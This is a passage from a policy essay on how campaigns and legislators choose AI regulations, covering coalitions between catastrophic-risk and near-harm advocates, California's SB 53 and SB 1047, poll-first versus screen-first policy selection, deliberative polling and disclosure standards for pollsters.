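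Researchers could separate these explanations better by tracking individual provisions instead of counting bills. For each provision in an AI bill, they could record whether legislators removed it, how much public support it had and what it would have cost companies. If legislators kept popular provisions more often than unpopular ones of similar cost, public opinion would seem to matter. If cost predicted the cuts and support did not, lobbying would be the better explanation. Comparing governors who can run again with those who can't would help show the effect of elections, though Newsom would be hard to classify because he could not run for governor again but might run for president.

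### Whether nearer harms can carry catastrophe with them

Advocates who think catastrophe wins few votes could combine it with issues that win more. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes the case for this, noting that extinction came last among the public's AI worries in the Seismic Foundation's survey. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress is bound to act on AI and that whoever is organised will shape what it does, so people worried about catastrophe need allies who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. McCoy says these problems share one cause, which is that unaccountable billionaires control the technology.

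*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also proposes building a coalition around the concentration of power. That may be easier to agree on than a specific danger, but it leaves open what the coalition would ask for. For instance, breaking up a large AI company would reduce its owners' power but could leave more companies racing to build the same dangerous systems.

Public anger might also make a catastrophe less likely even if nobody campaigns about it. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* describes three ways this could happen. Employees may be readier to expose dangerous practices if they expect the public to support them. Companies may make safety promises to improve their image, which activists and regulators can use against them. Local bans, investigations by state attorneys general and the threat of new laws may make companies more cautious.

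The essay acknowledges that companies may only pretend to change, and does not try to show in detail how addressing everyday worries would reduce the larger risks. Its best point, that public opinion is better at stopping things than at starting them, counts partly against its own argument. Public anger can block a building permit, but a testing programme for AI models needs experts, standards and a budget that outlasts the anger.

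The coalition approach has had one important success, the defeat in July 2025 of the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Children's groups and state officials opposed the ban for their own reasons. Less than three months later, California enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk. California might have been unable to enforce SB 53 if the ban had passed, so people who were mainly worried about nearer harms helped to protect it.

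The commentator Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), agrees that public feeling helped defeat the ban but draws the opposite lesson. He thinks senators took the opposition seriously because it seemed genuine and came through populist figures such as Steve Bannon. If AI safety funders had spent the previous year building a populist movement, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured.

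Leicht has several other objections to building a popular movement:

- Useful policies change too quickly. A movement that had formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable. Members may treat a change of goal as a betrayal.
- Supporters can't see whether they are winning. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can watch the risk of extinction fall.
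- Other causes may take over. Anger at large companies or concern for the environment brings in more people than arguments about losing control of AI, and those people will want their own policies.
- The movement's worst moments would damage the experts. Politicians who know little about AI safety may judge careful researchers by the most extreme protesters.

The risk with the strongest evidence is that other causes take over. In Social Change Lab's trial, messages about environmental harm mobilised people better than messages about extinction, and the local votes against data centres did not require anyone to test an AI model. An alliance with these voters would help defeat a federal ban on state laws, but it might help much less when a legislature is deciding whether to keep an audit requirement.

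The problem of changing policies seems easier to solve. A movement could ask for an agency with the power to update safety rules, rather than for a particular limit on computing power. That would make a duller slogan than "pause AI", but it wouldn't go out of date as quickly.

An attack since Leicht wrote has made his worry about experts' reputations more concrete. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The man police arrested had reportedly posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack, and one incident is little evidence about its members, but opponents could still use the connection. Transformer suggests instead that political organising gives angry people a better outlet than violence, which is plausible but hard to test.

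The two sides disagree mostly about whether to build one large movement or keep the groups separate. Leicht recommends narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, but he isn't against working on nearer harms. His example is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has worked on laws against sexual images of children and also supported SB 53. Under either plan, work on nearer harms can win allies and credibility for catastrophic-risk measures.

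Whichever plan advocates choose, the benefit depends on what the resulting laws require. These are four common types:

| Type of law | Who has to act | What they have to do | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and chatbots, such as California's SB 243 | Companies that run companion chatbots | Tell users they are talking to AI, respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, keep sexual content from minors | Very small |
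| AI in the workplace | Employers | Limit monitoring and automated hiring or firing | Almost none |
| Local bans on data centres | Builders | Build elsewhere or not at all | Small, unless many places do the same |
| Advanced models, such as SB 53 | The largest AI developers | Publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Direct, but limited without audits |

A company could obey a chatbot law while its model helped a trained biologist design a virus. The law would also not cover a dangerous model that the company used only internally. Supporters of catastrophic-risk measures therefore can't assume that every law restraining AI companies brings them closer to their goal.

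Some requirements could reduce both kinds of harm. For example, a law might make developers let outside testers check every major model before release for whether it encourages self-harm and whether it helps with biological weapons. Parents' groups could support such a law for their own reasons, and safety advocates would get the system of outside testing they want. This works only if the law covers the model and its developer. If it covers only "companion chatbots", a later measure against catastrophic risk would have little to build on.

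### Popular measures that do harm or do nothing

Poll-based selection can also keep policies that it should remove. Polls have found majorities for a pause on new data centres and, when the alternative was no regulation, for a temporary ban on more powerful AI. Neither result shows whether the policy would work or what its downsides would be.

A drastic policy can be reasonable. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everybody has good reason to want a worldwide halt, even at great expense. But a halt in one country might let developers elsewhere catch up, and a ban on data centres in one state might only move them to another. Respondents can approve of the goal without having considered either problem.

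Hall expects the risk of bad policy to be greatest after a shock. He predicts a real populist backlash if unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI, though he admits the number is speculative. Politicians would then adopt whatever ideas were available, which he fears would include bans on AI in whole industries, taxes on computing power regardless of its use, and symbolic breakups of companies. He proposes developing better policies beforehand, including some that take effect only when unemployment reaches a set level.

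Legislators could write a catastrophic-risk measure in the same way. A law passed now might require outside approval to release a model once tests show that it can seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Companies would need no extra approval until then, which could reduce their opposition. But the law would need tests that companies couldn't easily manipulate, and somebody independent to run them.

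A safety measure can also be popular and useless. Warren's loyalty oath, for example, promised to protect a frightened public, but he had reason to think it wouldn't. The pandering formula applies here too, since voters will approve of an AI safety law that does nothing and probably won't discover the mistake before the next election. Because catastrophes are rare, politicians risk little by neglecting safety or by passing rules that only appear to provide it.

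Most respondents to an issue poll would probably support a law requiring safety plans whether or not anyone checked that companies followed them, because a short description makes both versions sound responsible. The version without checks may even poll better. The least popular part of SB 1047 was the proposed state division for overseeing compliance, so a campaign that used the poll to trim the bill would cut that division before any of the rules.

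## Ordering the steps to limit the damage

A campaign is less likely to cut enforcement from a safety law if it decides what the law needs before it sees any polling and learns which provisions are popular. Polls can show how to win support for a policy, but not whether the policy would work.

### A safer order

1. Screen every policy on the list for whether it would work, what it would cost and how bad the harm it addresses could be. People who disagree about AI should make these estimates separately, before any polling. Someone who already knows that a job guarantee is popular will find it easier to believe that the government could run one.

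2. Return the policies that fail, with reasons, and let their supporters redraft them once. A bad draft may contain a decent idea, and changing it is easier before the adverts have run.

3. Reserve one place in the platform for a measure whose benefit voters can't observe, because politicians can neglect such measures without losing votes. Do this before polling, or it will look like an excuse for ignoring the results.

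4. Poll only the policies that passed. Tell respondents what each would cost and give them the best argument against it. With fewer policies to test, the campaign can afford more respondents for each.

5. Use the results to choose words, timing and allies. A testing law might do better if the campaign talks about biological weapons instead of extinction, waits until Congress takes up a larger AI bill, or wins over parents' groups by adding tests for self-harm. Retest the winning message on new people.

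6. Drop a policy because of its polling only under a rule written in advance. For example, the campaign might require that most people who take a side oppose the policy in two separate polls, after hearing arguments that both camps accepted, as in the co-written poll on SB 1047. Several messages by the policy's own supporters should also have failed.

Low salience is not one of those reasons. A party can promise a testing law in its platform and run ads only about electricity bills. Popularists mostly care about what a party talks about, so many of them could accept this. But a politician can quietly abandon a promise that few voters heard, so the groups that wanted it have to keep up the pressure after the election.

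CSAIP polled its 79 economic policies first and plans to combine the results with policy analysis. It warns that policymakers shouldn't abandon unpopular policies that match the scale of the problem, but they can only follow that advice if somebody has worked out which policies those are.

### Three policies in both orders

Suppose a campaign has room for two policies and is considering three from the invented list in the previous section. The costs and the experts' verdicts are also invented. The testing law covers frontier models, the most capable ones.

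| Policy | Support | Votes gained in a message test | Yearly cost | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job guarantee | 58% | 1.6 points | $180 billion | Fails: the government couldn't create 3 million useful jobs in time |
| Chatbot rule for children | 74% | 0.9 points | $0.2 billion | Passes |
| Testing law for frontier models | 78% | 0.2 points | $0.3 billion | Passes |

The two orders give different platforms:

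| | Poll first, then screen | Screen first, then poll |
|---|---|---|
| Left after one step | Job guarantee, chatbot rule | Chatbot rule, testing law |
| Left after both steps | Chatbot rule | Chatbot rule, testing law |

The campaign that polls first ends up with an empty place, and its experts never look at the testing law.

The order matters only because the campaign keeps just the two policies with the most votes. If it kept every policy with at least 50% support, all three would pass the poll, the job guarantee would fail the screening, and the same two policies would remain in either order.

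Screening first doesn't always save the testing law, either. Suppose supporters of the job guarantee redraft it to cover 300,000 people in the worst-hit areas, at $18 billion a year. The experts accept this version, and it gains 1.2 points in a message test. That leaves three policies competing for two places, and the testing law comes last again.

The reserved place would keep the testing law in but push the chatbot rule out. The campaign would apparently give up 0.7 points (0.9 − 0.2), although that difference is too small to detect in a message test with a standard error of 2 points. It would also give up whatever the chatbot rule would have done for children, which is a real loss.

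Whether that is worth it depends on estimates that experts will dispute. If an AI-assisted attack that would kill 10,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year, it causes 100 deaths a year on average. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so a law costing $300 million a year is worthwhile if it prevents about 23 deaths a year, which means cutting the chance of an attack by 23%. If the attack would kill a million people, a cut of 0.23% would be enough. A campaign should publish both figures, because an expert who thinks only the smaller attack is plausible could reasonably reject the law.

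Any sponsor of a policy with no visible results could ask for the reserved place. Supporters should therefore have to name something that outsiders can check within a year or two, such as how many models the testers examined and how often a company changed a model because of the testers' findings. This would make it harder to reserve the place for a safety law that does nothing.

### Polls that inform people first

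A *deliberative poll* surveys a sample of citizens before and after they study and discuss an issue. It is meant to show what people would think of a testing law if they understood it, which an ordinary poll can't do. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method and that his laboratory at Stanford has run more than 150 such polls.

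Participants read a balanced briefing, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. In many of these polls, a control group answers the same questions without deliberating, which helps separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes Stanford's online version, in which software moderates the groups and participants write and rank the questions for the experts.

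In October 2025, Stanford held a deliberative poll on the AI law that Colorado had passed in 2024. The law regulated algorithms that make or influence important decisions about people, for example in hiring, housing and health care, rather than chatbots. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* gives these numbers:

| | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
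| United States | 202 | 273 |
| Colorado | 52 | 67 |

The topics also included consumer rights and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. With groups this small, support for a provision would have to differ by about 9 percentage points between the national participants and their control group, or about 18 points in Colorado, before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's answers before and after makes the estimates more precise, but 52 people are still very few for judging opinion in Colorado, whose law was under discussion.

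Deliberation can change opinion a great deal. In 2019, Fishkin brought 523 Americans to Dallas for an event called America in One Room. One proposal was for the government to give every newborn a bond that would grow until the child turned 18. Bzdek (2026) recounts in *Can deliberation save democracy?* that support among Democrats fell from 62% to 21% once they had considered the cost. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%.

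The bond is a warning for supporters of a job guarantee, which is also popular, expensive and easy to describe without mentioning its price. But such large changes are unusual. In the four American deliberative polls that Hewitt and colleagues used, one of which was about AI chatbots, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The Program for Public Consultation gives people information but no discussion. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* is the questionnaire for a 20-minute online survey of 1,202 adults in summer 2025. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government-approved test before anyone could use them for decisions on things like loans, hiring and medical claims. Respondents read a briefing, then five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. Majorities found all ten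 convincing, with 77–84% saying so of the arguments in favour and 59–69% of those against. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

The researchers didn't ask for people's views before the briefing, so the survey can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind. A rough substitute is to compare it with the shorter questions in the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026), which respondents apparently answered without a long briefing. The 2024 figures come from the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence*:

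| Proposal | Early 2024, briefed | Summer 2025, briefed | February 2026, short question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for AI that makes important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 81% | 74% | 79% |
| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | Not asked | 77% |

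The briefings don't seem to have made much difference, which suggests that support for these proposals can survive some opposition. But the surveys had different respondents, dates and wordings, so the comparison isn't clean. The arguments against testing also included the claim that companies would pass the cost on to consumers, but no estimate of that cost, and cost defeated the newborn bond. The researchers could settle much of this by giving a random half of their next sample the short question and the other half the full briefing with a price.

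The 2025 survey's briefing mentioned that highly autonomous AI might become uncontrollable, but none of the survey's proposals dealt with that danger. The 2024 survey had included one that did, the treaty on large-scale AI.

### Limits of informed opinion

Deliberation is expensive. Even at $2,000 a person for travel, a hotel and a payment, bringing 523 people to Dallas would cost over $1 million, before paying any staff. Most eligible people also don't come. Participedia reports that of the 2,741 eligible people who completed the first questionnaire for America in One Room, 526 became delegates, or about one in five. Pollsters can match delegates to the population by age or party, but people willing to give up a weekend for politics may differ in other ways.

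Whoever writes the briefing has a lot of influence. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the one for the 2025 survey, according to the Program for Public Consultation's release, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That helps, but AI is harder to brief people on than immigration. A briefing can include figures on how much tax immigrants pay, but nobody has measured the chance of losing control of AI. Respondents learned from the 2024 briefing that more than half of surveyed AI experts saw at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, possibly including human extinction, and that other experts considered such fears unrealistic. Leaving out either point might have changed their answers.

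The partners in a deliberative poll may also have a stake in its subject. According to Stanford CDDRL, Fishkin's laboratory ran a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users, with Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and three other companies. Readers should know who chose the questions and approved the briefing, even though the collaboration doesn't make the results wrong.

A campaign also has to win votes from people who haven't deliberated. If 62% of Democrats like a newborn bond and only 21% would like it after a weekend of study, a candidate may still win a primary by proposing it. Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have suggested a public holiday before elections on which everyone could deliberate, and *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether AI-assisted moderators could make mass discussion practical. Until something like that exists, campaigns can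 use deliberative polls to screen out policies whose support collapses when people learn the cost, and ordinary polls to plan the election.

Cheaper substitutes have had mixed results. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans to talk with one of six AI models, most of them about policies from the earlier deliberative polls. After about ten minutes of conversation, average opinion on the policies tended to move in the same directions as in those polls, but the gap between the parties didn't narrow. The six models had similar effects, so no company's model stood out as biased. Still, every AI developer has an interest in how the government regulates AI, so a pollster shouldn't let a developer's chatbot be respondents' only source of information about a testing law.

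Simulating the whole event worked much worse. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, the share in favour rose from 57% to 59%, and the government followed the result and finished the reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) recreated the participants as AI agents, using their survey records. Two versions of the simulation started with 47% and 69.5% in favour. After three rounds of debate they ended at about 44% and 45%, so a government that followed either one would have cancelled the reactors.

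### What a sponsor should publish

Readers can judge how a campaign chose its policies only if they can see what it rejected. A sponsor should publish:

- the full wording of every question, in order, with any text or video that people saw beforehand;
- every policy it asked about, including those it left out of the press release;
- every message it tested, with the scores, standard errors and number of respondents;
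- where the respondents came from, when they answered, how many quit and how the pollster weighted the answers;
- who paid, who wrote the questions and whether the funder campaigns on the subject;
- the rule for dropping policies, and when the sponsor adopted it.

The code of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, requires members who release results to say who paid for the research and who carried it out. They must also give the exact wording behind those results, any earlier text that could have influenced the answers, and details of the sample, dates and weighting. But they don't have to publish the results they chose not to release, or the messages that lost, and the disclosure rules don't cover research that a campaign keeps to itself.

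A poll can therefore follow the code and still mislead. Suppose a group tests 20 policies that each have 48% support, with a standard error of 2 points. The highest result will average about 52% (48 + 1.87 × 2), so the group can announce that a majority supports that policy while accurately disclosing everything the code requires.

Some organisations already publish a good deal about their surveys. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full spread of answers from both rounds of its survey. The Program for Public Consultation's 2025 questionnaire includes the wording, the panels, the range of weights and the response rate of 7.9%, but doesn't name a funder. The published questions include one for catching dishonest respondents, which lists getting a licence to operate a submarine among the things they might have done in the past week.

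How a pollster chose the questions can affect what a result shows. The Program for Public Consultation found majorities in both parties for 106 policies in 2026, but it had picked the questions because similar ones had won such majorities in its earlier surveys. The result is therefore good evidence that this agreement has lasted, but not of how often the parties agree in general. The release explains the selection, but people who read only the headline will miss it.

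### Objections to screening by experts

Experts have interests too, and a closed screening process can hide them. For example, Colorado Governor Jared Polis asked a hand-picked group to redraft the same law in October 2025, the month of Stanford's deliberative poll. The group met behind closed doors, often with business and technology groups on one side of the negotiations, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reported that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents the industry, took part and voted to move the group's proposal forward.

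In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law with a lighter one. Companies that use AI for important decisions no longer need a detailed risk management policy or a lengthy impact assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Working in private may have helped the group agree, since an earlier task force under the law's own sponsor had failed to do so. But outsiders can't easily tell whether Colorado dropped the required assessments because they did little good or because they cost companies money.

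In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) objects that powerful people make nearly all the key decisions about AI in private. Screening could make this worse. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and many of the others depend on grants from funders who already worry about catastrophe. The theory of pandering supports expert decisions only if enough experts want what is good for the public. In the earlier example from Maskin and Tirole's model, the unelected officials did better than voters because 70% of them shared the public's aims. If only half had, they would have done worse.

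Openness is the best remedy for expert bias because it gives outsiders a chance to find it, though it doesn't remove it. The campaign should publish each expert's employer, funding, estimates and reasons, and include experts with opposing interests. It could also let a small citizens' panel question the experts and send back any verdict the experts can't explain.

The other serious objection is that a policy can't protect anyone if it doesn't pass. Suppose a strict testing law would save 50 lives a year but has a 10% chance of passing, while a weaker one would save 20 and has a 60% chance. The strict law saves 5 lives a year on average (0.1 × 50) and the weaker one 12 (0.6 × 20), so a campaign that could propose only one should choose the weaker law. It should also check that the weaker law still contains the provisions that would save those 20 lives.

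Polls are only part of the evidence for those chances. The governor vetoed SB 1047 despite 62% support, so it also helps to ask people who know the legislature. The objection is weaker against a testing law, which isn't unpopular, than against a ban on more powerful AI, which only 21% chose over guardrails in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. Supporters of a ban may have to spend years arguing for it outside election campaigns, as activists for same-sex marriage did. A campaign that turns the ban down can keep a record of its estimated benefits, costs and polling, and reconsider it if opinion changes.
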